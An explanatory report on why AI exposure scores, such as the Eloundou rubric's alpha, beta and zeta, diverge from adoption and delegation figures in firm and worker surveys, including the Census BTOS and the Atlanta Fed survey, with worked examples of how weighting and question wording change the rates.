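# Why task exposure measures diverge from observed AI adoption inside organisations

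## What do exposure, adoption and delegation mean?

AI exposure is the share of an occupation's tasks that artificial intelligence could speed up substantially, whether or not anyone uses it for them. Adoption is the actual use of AI at work, which researchers count by firm, by worker or by task. Delegation is a narrower form of adoption in which an organisation lets AI carry out a task or make a decision, and people at most check the result.

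Measures of exposure, adoption and delegation give very different figures for the same work. The AI company Anthropic compared exposure ratings with its own records of what people ask its Claude models to do. For computer and mathematical occupations, the ratings implied that language models, the technology behind chatbots, could speed up 94% of tasks, while Claude's recorded use covered 33%. Economists follow both kinds of figure for early signs of lost jobs. Some forecasters are concerned more broadly about gradual disempowerment, the slow loss of human influence over the economy, the state and culture as AI replaces human participation in them. They need to know what organisations have already handed over to AI, which exposure scores do not measure.

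### Work as a bundle of tasks

Nearly all of this research takes a task-based view of work. *The "Task Approach" to Labor Markets* (Autor, 2013) defines a task as "a unit of work activity that produces output". An occupation is a bundle of such tasks, and technology affects individual tasks rather than the occupation as a whole. In Autor's example of the airport check-in counter, machines replaced agents at printing boarding passes and assigning seats, and helped gate agents find alternative flights faster.

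*Tasks at work* (Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo, 2025) applies the idea to a whole product. Making a smartphone requires design, chip-making, assembly, quality control, inventory management, marketing and transport, and producers must assign each task to a type of worker or machine. For example, craft workers, low-skilled workers or robots can do the assembly.

What a machine can do does not settle who gets the task. Nissan, Autor notes, used many industrial robots to build cars in Japan and far fewer in India, where wages were about a tenth of the Japanese level. The robots were probably just as capable in both countries. In Autor's model each task goes to whoever, or whatever, performs it at the lowest cost. Put simply, a machine takes over task *i* only when

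r / k(i) < w / l(i)

where r is the hourly cost of the machine, k(i) is the amount of the task it completes in an hour, w is the hourly wage, and l(i) is the amount a worker completes in an hour. An exposure score is, at best, evidence about k(i). An employer has to weigh all four terms.

To apply the task view, researchers need a list of tasks. For the United States, they usually take it from O\*NET, a free database that the U.S. Department of Labor sponsors and updates through surveys of workers, with some help from occupation experts. O\*NET has more than 900 occupation profiles, and its current version lists 18,838 task statements, with ratings of their importance, relevance and frequency. A typical statement is "Authorize drug refills and provide prescription information to pharmacies." The database also groups similar statements into 2,087 broader activities that cut across occupations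 and are short enough to use in survey questions.

Autor had two reservations about such databases, and both still apply. A single profile per occupation hides the differences between people who share a job title, and it becomes outdated as employers reassign tasks. According to O\*NET's *What's New?* (2026), the August 2026 release renewed the task ratings of 205 occupations, so the ratings for most occupations predate that release.

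### From feasible to delegated

Several steps separate a task that AI could do from one that it does. Current AI has to be able to do the task. Someone has to build a usable tool, and the employer has to make it available and permit its use. Some workers then try it, and some of them come to use it regularly. Finally, the organisation may hand the whole task to AI. *Who Delegates to AI?* (Lee, Cheon and Kim, 2026) arranges earlier research in much the same order, as four layers: what AI can do, what existing tools make usable, what workers use, and what they commit to AI.

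Not every exposed task goes on to be adopted or delegated. Raters judged that a language model could greatly speed up the drug-refill task, and Anthropic agreed, but it had not observed Claude doing the task. Anthropic suggests that legal constraints, software requirements and human verification steps can slow such uses. *Position* (2026), a paper on predicting AI's effects on labour, adds missing data, managers' beliefs, workers' acceptance and the cost of complementary investments. These are all forms of friction, which means anything that prevents or delays a technically feasible use of AI.

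The steps do not nest perfectly. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a working paper from the US Census Bureau, found that 18% of firms used AI in a business function, while in 23% of firms workers used it for their tasks. Some staff evidently use AI before their employer has formally adopted it. The paper also found firms that had adopted AI but whose workers did not use it for their tasks. *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026), which used a 2024 European survey, found that exposure strongly predicted who used generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code), but some people used it even in the least exposed occupations.

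Each kind of data covers a different part of this sequence, and exposure scores cover the beginning. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026) describes the most influential ratings as judgments of whether a language model, alone or with added software, could halve the time a task takes without reducing quality. Because the ratings include added software, Lee and colleagues treat them as a measure of availability. That is generous, since a rater judges only whether such software is plausible, not whether any employer has bought or allowed it.

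Firm surveys measure adoption as employers report it. The Census Bureau asks businesses whether they use AI in any business function, so a firm where one accountant uses AI counts the same as a firm that uses it in every department. The unit counted greatly affects the adoption rate. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares three US surveys from late 2025 with headline rates of 18%, 41% and 78%. The lowest is a share of firms, and the middle one is a share of workers using generative AI. The highest weights each firm by its number of employees, and Allen interprets it as an upper bound on access to AI at work. He does not favour any of the three, because the right figure depends on the question.

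Even a purchase is weak evidence of use. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) covers organisations that pay for OpenAI's ChatGPT Enterprise, and its data include weeks when an organisation had an active account but nobody used it.

Worker surveys measure AI use closer to the level of individual tasks. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) uses a survey in which respondents give their occupation and then see its ten most important O\*NET activities. They tick the ones they perform, and then the ones for which they regularly use generative AI. The researchers then calculate the share of people performing each activity who use AI for it. This covers use and regular use, but not how much of the activity the AI does. A worker who has AI polish one paragraph of a report and a worker who has it write the whole report can both tick the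 same box.

Usage logs, the records of what people and programs ask an AI service to do, have the opposite strengths. They contain actual requests but nothing about people who made none, and Bick and colleagues point out that they usually omit the user's occupation. Chatterji and colleagues could link many accounts to job titles, but only within ChatGPT Enterprise, so their data excluded use through personal accounts. Logs are also weak evidence of delegation because, as Lee and colleagues argue, a prompt takes so little commitment that the same entry could come from someone idly curious or from a worker who relies on AI every day.

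To measure delegation, Lee and colleagues collected about 888,000 "skill" files from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Each file contains instructions for doing a particular job, written for an AI agent, a system that carries out work in several steps. They scored occupations by how closely their O\*NET tasks resembled the descriptions in these files. The scores correlated much more strongly with a measure of AI's technical capability (a rank correlation of 0.56) than with Claude usage (0.26), so the occupations for which people build agents are often not the ones where they chat with Claude most. People who publish such files are mostly technically skilled early adopters, and a file shows that someone meant to hand a task over, not that an employer did so. The index also only ranks occupations and doesn't measure shares of working time.

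### Augmentation, automation and delegation

Suppose a furniture retailer receives refund requests by email. One clerk reads a request, asks a chatbot for a draft, corrects the amount and the tone, and sends the reply. This is augmentation, because a person works through the task with the AI. A second clerk pastes the request and the refund policy into the chatbot, asks for a decision and a reply, and sends whatever comes back. This is automation, because the AI completes the task with little or no human input. The retailer has made no decision in either case, and may not know that the clerks use AI. It delegates the task when management connects an AI system to the mailbox and the payment system, lets it settle every request under $100, and has a supervisor read a sample on Fridays.

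Sources use these labels differently. Anthropic describes augmentation as collaborating with Claude and automation as delegating to it, so its use of "delegate" covers the second clerk's single email. In the Census Bureau's paper, 66% of users rely on AI solely to augment tasks.

That figure does not imply that wages are safe. Acemoglu and colleagues object to "augmenting technology" as a catchphrase for everything that works alongside people. In their framework, a tool that makes workers more productive at tasks they already do can still lower their wages, especially when demand for those tasks grows little as they get cheaper. New tasks for people raise wages. Automation always reduces the labour share, the part of national income paid to workers rather than to owners of capital.

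Heavy delegation changes the work left for people. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026 interactive AI agents at the company worked six times as many hours as employees. Even for non-technical staff, reading everything their agents produced would have taken half the working week. Employees responded by building tools to monitor the agents. An AI developer is a very unusual employer, but the case shows why "people check the result" can mean anything from reading every line to glancing at a dashboard.

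### One occupation, several true figures

A hypothetical occupation shows how much correct figures can differ. It has 1,000 workers, each with tasks that would take 40 hours a week without AI. Exposed tasks, permission and use are spread evenly, and nobody uses AI without permission.

| Step | Share of the previous step | Hours a week | Share of all hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks | – | 40,000 | 100% |
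| AI could speed the task up | 80% | 32,000 | 80% |
| The firm permits the tool | 50% | 16,000 | 40% |
| The worker is a user | 60% | 9,600 | 24% |
| The worker uses AI on this work | 40% | 3,840 | 9.6% |
| The firm hands the task over whole | 25% | 960 | 2.4% |

A researcher who scores exposure reports 80%. An employment-weighted survey of firms yields 50%, the share of workers whose employer permits the tool. A survey of all 1,000 workers finds 300 users, or 30%, and the same survey limited to workers with permission yields 60%. Asking users how much of their exposed work involves AI yields 40%. An analyst with perfect logs finds that 25% of the work done with AI has been handed over whole. All of these figures are correct, but only the last line of the table shows how much of the occupation's work AI has taken over, which is 2.4%.

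Using a figure from one step of the chain in another gives the wrong result. For example, replacing the 60% with the 30% from the general worker survey lowers the result to 1.2%, because it counts the lack of permission twice. Wider permission and use would raise the delegated share more than greater exposure would. The share would rise only to 3% if AI improved until every task was exposed and nothing else changed, but to 8% if every firm permitted the tool and every worker used it at today's intensity.

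One weakness of the table is that it holds the list of tasks fixed. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) reports interviews with people at 58 companies that use Claude, who said that the most valuable uses often involved reorganising roles and workplaces around AI. A firm that redesigns a job may drop some tasks and create others, and multiplying along the old list won't capture those changes.

No dataset measures exposure, adoption and delegation together for a single occupation. Analysts compare an exposure score with a survey or a usage log, find a gap, and have to work out how much of it comes from measurement and how much from friction. The measurement part arises because one source counts firms and another counts hours, or because a log covers only one company's customers. The rest is friction, which is work that AI could feasibly do but that people actually do without it.

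A forecaster also needs to know how long the friction will last. Some friction lasts as long as its cause. For example, low wages kept robots scarce in Nissan's Indian plant, regardless of what the robots could do. Other friction may fade with practice. Bick and colleagues found that experienced users apply generative AI to more of their tasks, which is consistent with people learning it for one clear purpose and then using it in the rest of their work.

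## How are exposure scores built?

Researchers build most exposure scores by taking a list of tasks, having people or AI models judge what AI could do for each one, and averaging the judgments over each occupation. The most widely cited ratings come from *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023), a study led by a team at OpenAI and published in *Science* in 2024.

### The rubric of Eloundou and colleagues

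Raters imagine a worker of average expertise who has a laptop and access to OpenAI's most powerful language model of the time. They judge whether the model would let this worker finish a task in half the time or less, at equal quality. Quality counts as equal if the person who receives the work would not notice or care that a model had helped. Each task then gets one of four labels:

- **E0, no exposure.** The model saves less than half the time or makes the result worse. Tasks that need a lot of human interaction, such as in-person demonstrations, also belong here.
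- **E1, direct exposure.** A chatbot alone halves the time. Examples are translating a text, summarising a medium-length document, and writing code for something people used to do by hand.
- **E2, exposure through added software.** The chatbot alone is not enough, but "it is easy to imagine" software built on the model that would halve the time, such as a tool that searches a company's own documents.
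- **E3, exposure through image capabilities.** The worker also needs a system that can view and create images. The researchers merged this label with E2 in all their analyses.

The imagined model handled only text, took in at most 2,000 words of context, and had no information from the past year unless the user supplied it. Summarising a document longer than that word limit therefore counted as E2.

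The rubric's examples show how broad the E2 category is. Negotiating a contract is E2 because each party could write down its point of view and have the model resolve the dispute, although many people would first have to accept such a tool. Prescribing allergy medication is also E2, even though a human still has to make the final decision, according to the rubric's explanation.

The researchers and a group of annotators who had reviewed model outputs for OpenAI applied the rubric to O\*NET's 2,087 detailed activities and some of its tasks. The annotators mostly did not know which occupations an activity belonged to, although the same activity can involve different work in different occupations. For example, "Execute sales or other financial transactions" covers both a casino cashier who cashes cheques in person and an online merchant who emails confirmations. An early version of OpenAI's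 GPT-4 also rated all 19,265 tasks, and its prompt included each task's occupation.

Human and GPT-4 ratings agreed 80.8% of the time on whether a task was directly exposed (E1). Both applied that label to only about 15% of tasks, so random labelling at the same rate would produce about 75% agreement. The correlation between the two sets of ratings was just 0.22. They were much more strongly correlated, at 0.65, on whether a task was exposed at all, with or without added software, and agreed on 82.1% of tasks. Eloundou and colleagues treated the human ratings as their main results, but later studies have often used the GPT-4 ratings instead.

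### Alpha, beta and zeta

The labels produce three scores for each occupation. If E1 and E2 stand for the shares of tasks with each label, and E2 includes the image tasks, then

α = E1

β = E1 + 0.5 × E2

ζ = E1 + E2

Alpha is a lower bound, because it counts only what the model can do alone. Zeta is an upper bound, because it counts imagined software as if it already existed. Beta, the researchers' preferred score, gives software-dependent tasks half weight because someone still has to invest in the software. (The published data and some later papers call zeta "gamma".)

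Take an occupation with 20 tasks, of which 4 need only the model, 10 need added software and 6 are unexposed:

α = 4 / 20 = 0.20

β = (4 + 0.5 × 10) / 20 = 0.45

ζ = (4 + 10) / 20 = 0.70

The beta score of 0.45 does not mean that AI could speed up 45% of the tasks. An occupation with 9 directly exposed tasks and 11 unexposed ones would also score 0.45, even though none of its exposed tasks needs new software. The scores also don't measure the share of working time saved. If all 20 tasks took equally long and AI exactly halved the time for each exposed task, the worker would save 35% of the week counting the tasks exposed under zeta, or 10% counting only those exposed under alpha.

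Exposure scores also depend on how tasks are weighted. In some analyses, Eloundou and colleagues gave the tasks that O\*NET calls "core" twice the weight of "supplemental" ones. If the 4 directly exposed tasks were core and the other 16 supplemental, the scores would rise to 0.33, 0.54 and 0.75.

The paper's best-known finding, which uses beta, is that about 80% of US workers were in occupations with at least 10% of their tasks exposed, and about 19% were in occupations with at least half exposed. Based on the human ratings, that second share is only 3% under alpha but 49% under zeta, entirely because the two measures differ in how much they count software that hasn't been built.

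### Scores built from abilities, patents and surveys

Several exposure scores that predate ChatGPT are not based on a language model's effect on task time. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) compares seven exposure models, including three of these earlier scores.

Felten, Raj and Seamans built their exposure scores from abilities. They recruited 2,000 people in the United States through an online crowdwork platform, 200 for each of ten AI applications, and asked whether the application could be used for each of 52 abilities in O\*NET. An occupation scores high if it relies on abilities that respondents linked to AI. The researchers standardised the scores of 774 occupations to an average of 0, so a score measures only an occupation's exposure relative to others.

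Webb compared the text of AI patents with the text of task descriptions, on the assumption that inventors patent what they expect a technology to do. He then averaged the task scores within each occupation, giving more weight to frequent, important and relevant tasks. Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and Rock instead had crowdworkers rate work activities against a rubric for "suitability for machine learning". Eloundou and colleagues modelled their method mainly on this approach.

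These scores partly disagree about which occupations are exposed. Eloundou and colleagues tried to predict their scores from wages and the earlier measures of AI, software, robots and routine work, which together explained 60% to 73% of the variation. Suitability for machine learning clearly predicted higher scores. The abilities score mostly added nothing once the other measures were included, and Webb's separate score for robots predicted lower scores, since language models do no physical work. *AI Exposure Scores*, a review by Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026), cites later work by Frank and colleagues, who found that scores from a decade of studies correlate weakly with one another and sometimes negatively. A ranking of "the most exposed jobs" therefore depends heavily on which score the analyst uses.

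All of these measures also give everyone in an occupation the same score. The Generative AI Susceptibility Index (GAISI), from *How Exposed Are UK Jobs to Generative AI?* (2025), instead scores each worker. It uses the UK's Skills and Employment Survey, in which workers report what they do in their jobs. Several language models rate the survey's tasks, and each worker's score depends on both their occupation and the tasks they report, so two accountants can have different scores. GAISI's exposure threshold is a time saving of 25% rather than 50%, which makes its figures hard to compare with American ones.

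A British survey also avoids the need to match American occupation codes to British ones, as researchers outside the United States must do with their own country's codes when they use O\*NET-based scores. Lund and colleagues give the example of a Danish study that could include only occupations with a clean match.

### How much the rater matters

The OECD and the International Monetary Fund rely on task-based exposure frameworks, and the US Bureau of Labor Statistics published *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* in August 2026. Three papers from 2026 show how much exposure scores depend on choices that few readers see.

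Yin, Vu and Persico (2026), in *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5 rate the same tasks that GPT-4 had rated, using the same rubric. Agreement between raters fell as low as 57%. According to Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?*, average exposure ranged from 14% to 51% depending on the rater, and the share of occupations at high risk ranged from 3% to 51%. The Financial Times article *Who decides which jobs AI will take?* reports that GPT-4 rated economists' exposure at 10%, GPT-5 at just over 50% and Claude at 80%.

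Progress in AI probably explains part of this. GPT-5 rated jobs as roughly twice as exposed as GPT-4 had, and its training data included information about newer AI systems. But the lowest ratings came from Gemini 2.5 and the highest from Claude 4.5, both released in the same year, so the models must also have interpreted the question differently. Claude rated supervisory jobs, from chief executives to factory supervisors, as highly exposed, while Gemini rated them very low. Lund and colleagues note that disagreement was greatest in supervisory jobs and in those that mix mental and physical work, where a list of separate tasks describes the job least well.

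The choice of rater also affected estimates of AI's effect on employment. Under one model's ratings, US counties with more exposed jobs had statistically significant employment losses. Under another's, the estimate was positive but not significant, so it is better described as no clear effect than as job growth. Summaries of the study also differ. In IZA World of Labor's *Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk* (2026), Yin gives 14% to 51% as the share of occupations with high direct exposure, whereas the study's abstract describes a 3.6-fold difference in average exposure.

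Yin and colleagues recommend reporting results from several models. Their deeper objection is that the method is circular, because it uses the technology under study to measure that technology's reach. Using more models would show where their scores differ but would not remove a bias that all of them share.

Ratings from different models do not always differ this much. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) uses a different rubric, which rates what AI could learn through reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward). Its three rating models each scored between 42.8% and 43.9% of tasks at zero, and their average scores for the remaining tasks were 52.0, 52.1 and 59.6 out of 100. Deciding first whether a task qualifies at all, as this rubric requires, may leave less room for interpretation. But the paper also used different models from those used by Yin and colleagues, so the closer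 agreement may not be due to the rubric.

### How much the weights matter

In *Who Counts as Exposed?*, Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi built an index that anyone can inspect and recalculate. They had argued in *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors* (2026) that ratings need outside evidence and regular updates. For the new index, seven freely downloadable models rated 18,796 tasks. The models considered an AI agent that can browse the web and use ordinary office software through the worker's own account, but has no custom connection to the employer's systems. For each task, they received news and research passages about AI and facts about the occupation's working conditions. They then split the task into subtasks and chose the label that fitted the part taking the most time.

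The new ratings differ from GPT-4's mainly on software-dependent tasks. GPT-4 put 41.4% of tasks in E2 or E3, while the new models put 12% to 24% there. But six of the seven new models rated more tasks as directly exposed than GPT-4 did. The researchers then counted the US workers in occupations that scored above 0.5 under three weights for E2 and E3: 0 (alpha), 0.5 (beta) and 1 (zeta). The last column shows a version of the index that they adjusted to match recorded use of Claude.

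| Weight on E2 and E3 | 2023 GPT-4 ratings (millions of workers) | 2026 index (millions) | 2026 index adjusted to Claude use (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5 | 13.9 | 8.6 |
| 0.25 | 10.5 | 23.9 | 16.8 |
| 0.5 | 36.2 | 39.0 | 30.1 |
| 0.75 | 61.5 | 46.0 | 38.0 |
| 1 | 74.1 | 48.7 | 45.0 |

With the 2023 ratings, the number of exposed workers grows more than thirteenfold from the top row to the bottom. The weight also affects whether the new index finds more exposed workers or fewer. Mouchel and his co-authors argue that no data can settle which weight is right. That is true for software that nobody has built, because how much it should count depends on the purpose of the score. A training agency planning for next year needs a lower weight than one planning for the next decade. But data can show whether a particular tool now exists, so better data on available software would narrow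 the range.

The material given to the raters mattered almost as much. Without the passages, the working-condition facts and the instruction to split tasks, the unadjusted index counted 69.0 million exposed workers at a weight of 0.5, instead of 39.0 million. The experiment removed all three together, so it can't show which of them caused the difference.

Some occupations' scores changed a lot. In the version adjusted to Claude use, the score for court reporters fell from 0.96 under the 2023 ratings to 0.21, while the score for paralegals rose from 0.53 to 0.86. The new scores are not necessarily more accurate, because the models were small, each rated every task only once, and no outside group of people checked the labels.

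The choice of exposure score can also change conclusions about who is exposed. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (Yu, 2026) examines whether AI is likely to reach unpleasant jobs, as promoters of automation often promise. It combines 21 O\*NET items on hazards, harsh environments, repetition and lack of discretion, and compares them with Eloundou and colleagues' exposure score and Felten, Raj and Seamans' abilities score. The comparison spans 754 occupations, which cover 92% of US employment. In this case, more exposed occupations had better working conditions under both scores.

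When Yu accounted for physical demands, required preparation and wages, the link remained for the abilities score but was no longer distinguishable from zero for the language-model score. An analyst with only one of the scores would have reported a firmer conclusion than the evidence supports. Even if the scores had agreed, this would not have been independent confirmation, because both draw on O\*NET.

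### What the rubric leaves out

Even if every rater agreed, the rubric would omit much of what an employer considers before handing a task to AI.

A task counts as exposed if software could halve the time it takes, even when building and running that software would cost more than the time saved is worth. Beta's half weight roughly allows for this, but the weight is the same for a cheap plug-in and a five-year rebuild of a hospital's records system.

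Exposure scores also leave out the consequences of errors. Work counts as equal in quality if the recipient wouldn't notice or care that a model helped, but a patient may not notice that a prescription contains a dangerous dose. Two tasks with the same time saving get the same label, even if a mistake would waste a few minutes in one and kill someone in the other.

Whether the law or an employer allows AI to do a task has little effect on the task's exposure score, because raters were not told to check. The prescription example is rated as exposed even though a human must make the decision. Eloundou and colleagues noticed that human raters and GPT-4 tended to have trouble rating tasks where a rule or norm calls for human oversight, judgment or empathy.

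Exposure scores also don't account for demand. If AI halves the time needed to write a market report, clients may order twice as many reports, or the firm may need fewer analysts. The exposure score is the same in both cases. Eloundou and colleagues state that their score does not distinguish between AI that helps workers and AI that displaces them.

Raters judge tasks one at a time, but tasks in real jobs depend on each other. A lawyer who drafts a contract in half the time may still wait a week for the client's comments. Some knowledge, such as which client needs a phone call before receiving bad news, is also hard to write down as a task. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledged that if a list of tasks does not represent how most work gets done, their analysis "would largely be invalidated".

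They also called the 50% threshold somewhat arbitrary and expected real time savings to be smaller than their estimates. They warned that their annotators knew language models well but many of the occupations poorly. Above all, they offered the scores as a measure of technical potential and did not predict whether or when employers would adopt the technology. Lund and colleagues argue that other researchers and policymakers have often left out these caveats when reusing the scores.

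### Why the 2023 ratings can be both too low and too high

The 2023 ratings describe a model that could not browse the web or read a long report. Current AI can do both, and can carry out multi-step work in ordinary office software. Some tasks that raters marked as unexposed are now feasible, and others that raters thought would need software not yet built now need only a standard subscription. The 2023 ratings therefore probably understate what AI can do today in many occupations.

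Exposure scores can still greatly overstate use, because they omit cost, risk, permission and other factors that can keep an organisation from using AI for a task it could feasibly do. Bick and colleagues found that exposure scores explain some, but far from all, of the variation in adoption.

Suppose that AI could now speed up 3 of the 6 unexposed tasks in the 20-task occupation above, and that its workers use AI for 5 tasks. True exposure is then 85% and use is 25%, while the 2023 zeta score is 70%. That score is 15 percentage points too low as a measure of current exposure and 45 points too high as a measure of use. Re-rating the tasks for current AI would correct the exposure figure, but the gap between exposure and use would grow from 45 points to 60 without any change in the workplace.

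## What do surveys of firms and workers report?

Surveys of firms and workers measure AI use, which exposure scores leave out. In the US Census Bureau's latest survey, covering the two weeks to 1 November 2026, 25% of businesses reported using AI. In May 2026, about 45% of American workers reported using generative AI for their jobs. Both rates are higher than in late 2025. But most firms that use AI apply it to only a few kinds of work, and a typical user spends just a few hours a week using it.

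### Why the US rate was 18%, 41% and 78% at once

The three surveys that Allen compared for late 2025 put different questions to different people.

The 18% comes from the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS). The Bureau sends it to 200,000 businesses every two weeks, rotating through a sample of 1.2 million, and about 20,000 respond each time. Respondents report whether their business used AI in any function in the last two weeks. Each firm counts once, whatever its size.

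The 41% comes from the Real-Time Population Survey, which Bick and colleagues use to survey workers each quarter. About 5,000 adults aged 18 to 64 take part online for a small payment, and the researchers weight the answers to match official statistics on the population and its jobs. The question is "Do you use Generative AI for your job?"

The 78% comes from the Survey of Business Uncertainty, which the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta sends to business executives. In November 2025, 1,032 executives reported which of seven kinds of AI their firm used, including robotics, autonomous vehicles and text generation with language models. Because the rate is weighted by employment, it estimates the share of workers whose employer uses some form of AI, including workers who never use it themselves.

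Weighting firms by employment can greatly change the measured adoption rate. Suppose an economy has ten firms. One has 910 employees and uses AI, and the other nine have 10 employees each and don't. The adoption rate is 10% if every firm counts equally and 91% if firms are weighted by employment.

Share of firms = 1 / 10 = 10%

Employment-weighted rate = 910 / (910 + 9 × 10) = 91%

Adoption rates depend on whether a survey counts firms or workers. Suppose ten firms employ 1,000 people, 910 of them at one large firm. If only the large firm uses AI, the adoption rate is 10% of firms, but that firm employs 91% of workers. If only 91 people there use AI themselves, a survey of workers would yield a rate of 9.1%. If the nine small firms used AI and the large one did not, 90% of firms would be users, but they would employ only 9% of workers.

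The United States is closer to the first case. Firms with fewer than 50 employees make up 95% of firms but have only 27% of jobs. Those with 250 or more make up 0.9% of firms but have 56% of jobs, and are the most likely to use AI. Allen therefore thinks most of the difference between the surveys probably comes from what they count and which firms they sample.

The Census Bureau has since published its own employment-weighted rates in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, and they suggest that weighting explains less than that.

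| Survey and measure | Each firm counts once | Weighted by employment |
|---|---|---|
| BTOS: AI in any business function | 18% | 32% |
| BTOS: workers use AI for their tasks | 23% | 41% |
| Atlanta Fed: any of seven kinds of AI | 69% | 78% |
| Atlanta Fed: text generation with language models | 46% | 54% |

Weighting raises the main BTOS rate by 14 percentage points, but it remains 46 points below the Atlanta Fed's. The Atlanta Fed's sample heavily overrepresents large firms, but this can't explain the remaining gap. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), 37% of firms with at least 250 employees reported using AI. Even a sample made up entirely of such firms should therefore have produced a rate of around 37%, not 69%.

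Most of the remaining difference must come from what the surveys ask and who answers. Seeing a list of seven technologies helps executives remember uses they might otherwise forget, and some of those technologies have little to do with chatbots. The Atlanta Fed's weighted rate is 24 points lower for text generation alone. About a tenth of BTOS respondents don't know whether their business uses AI, and leaving them out would raise the 18% to about 20%. Allen adds that BTOS respondents may think the question means substantial use, and that senior executives may feel pressure to report AI use as a sign of efficiency.

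### How the Census question changed

Until November 2025, the BTOS asked whether a business used AI "in producing goods or services". The share answering yes rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% in late 2025 (Tabarrok, 2026, *AI and Employment*).

Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* (2026) quotes the Bureau's explanation for changing the wording of its survey question, which had confused respondents. Some did not regard their business as a producer of goods or services and thought the question did not apply to them. Others answered no even though they used AI for hiring, accounting or project management.

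On 17 November 2025 the Bureau began asking about AI use "in any of its business functions", and within weeks the rate nearly doubled to 17.3%, mainly because the new question counted use that the old one had missed. The two series therefore can't be joined. Multiplying the old rates by a fixed factor would not make them comparable, because the increase varied by industry. It was 47% in professional services but 159% in manufacturing, where a firm might well use AI in its office and not on its production line.

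The question has not changed since then, so the rates can be compared across almost 11 months. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a tabulation of the Census data by the consultancy Kent Applied, shows the national rate rising over that period from 17.3% to 24.6%, an increase of more than two-fifths. The latest figure covers the two weeks to 4 October 2026.

Willison (2026) reports in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* that an executive order then led the Bureau to change the wording again, to "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)". The question's examples, which used to include machine learning and voice recognition, now include generative tools for marketing, product design and coding, which more respondents may recognise. The first two surveys with this wording produced rates of 24.2% and 25.0%. They show no obvious break,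 but two surveys are too few to rule out a small one.

Large firms are still more likely to use AI. Averaged over the six surveys to early October 2026, 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees used it, compared with 33.5% of those with 100 to 249 and 27.9% of those with 50 to 99. The rates for the four groups of smaller firms were all between 21% and 24%. Firms with one to four employees had a slightly higher rate than those with five to 19, so adoption doesn't rise steadily with size.

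Weighting these rates by each group's share of jobs gives an average of about 34%. The true average is probably higher, because the calculation treats all firms with at least 250 employees alike, even though the largest of them use AI most.

### What firms use AI for

Between November 2025 and February 2026, the Census Bureau added a long list of questions about AI to the BTOS. About 117,000 businesses responded, only around 10% of those that received the questions. The Bureau weights the answers to represent all employers, but weighting can't fully correct for a difference in AI use between businesses that respond and similar ones that don't.

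The supplement listed 15 business functions, such as finance, human resources and customer service, and 57% of the firms that used AI did so in three or fewer. Sales and marketing was the most common, at 52% of firms using AI, followed by strategy and business development at 45% and IT at 41%. Firms were least likely to use AI in distribution, production and sourcing.

The range of tasks was similarly limited. According to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, workers were most likely to use generative AI for writing or editing (85%), searching for information or technical help (50%) and analysing documents (47%). In 65% of cases, they used it for no more than three kinds of task.

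In the same supplement, 66% of firms using AI said they used it only to augment those tasks. The rest used it to replace tasks or create new ones, and some of these also used it to augment tasks. Of the firms that had replaced tasks, 71% had replaced only a small number. This is the closest any large official survey comes to measuring automation, and it suggests that few American firms had handed much work over to AI by early 2026.

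Very few firms reported that AI had changed how many people they employed. In the supplement, 2.0% reported that AI had reduced their total employment in the last six months, 2.3% that it had increased it, and 95.7% that it had made no difference. Tabarrok points out that the answers had hardly changed in two years. When the Bureau asked the same question in the winter of 2023–24, 2.6% reported a decrease and 2.8% an increase. These are probably percentages of firms that use AI rather than of all firms, because only about 5% of all firms used AI that winter, yet 5.4% reported a change in employment. If so, about one American firm in 280 had reduced its workforce because of AI by early 2026.

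Counting the firms that report an effect of AI on employment gives each firm equal weight, even though a single large employer can cut more jobs than hundreds of small firms. The count may also miss some effects, because a manager who leaves a vacancy unfilled when AI takes over some of the work may not report it as an effect on employment.

Firms were more likely to cut jobs if they used AI in more business functions and had invested more in adapting their operations to it. Once the Census Bureau's economists accounted for both factors, they found no significant link between job cuts and workers' use of AI for their own tasks. AI built into the way a department operates is therefore a better sign of coming job losses than staff using chatbots to write emails. These are only correlations, though, and a firm that already planned to shrink may also have been more willing to reorganise around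 AI.

### What executives report

The 78% is based on the American answers to a survey in *Firm Data on AI*, for which Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) asked nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia the same questions between November 2025 and January 2026. On average across the four countries, 69% of firms used AI, most commonly to generate text.

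The researchers took unusual care over who responded. In the United States and Britain, staff telephone each executive to confirm their position before letting them take part, and respondents receive no payment. By one estimate the researchers cite, impostors can make up as much as 80% of respondents to paid online surveys of executives. Executives also know more about their firm's purchases than whoever fills in a government form, though they may know less about what their staff do with AI every day.

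More than two-thirds of the executives used AI in a typical week, but for an average of only 1.5 hours. This figure covers the executives' own use, not their employees' use.

Over 90% of respondents reported that AI had no effect on employment at their firm over the previous three years, and 89% reported no effect on sales per employee. They expected larger effects over the next three years. The earlier period began around the time of ChatGPT's release and ended before most of 2026's growth in adoption, so these answers cover the early years of generative AI, when its effects were likely to be smallest.

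British surveys differ as much as American ones. Yotzov and colleagues cite an official survey in which 9% of UK firms used AI in 2023, and one by the Institute of Directors, a business association, in which 49% did in 2025. The most useful British evidence on growth comes from a government survey now in its second round. *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026*, published in October 2026 by the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, reports adoption of 32%, up from 16% a year earlier. It is based on 3,503 telephone interviews with a representative sample of businesses between January and April.

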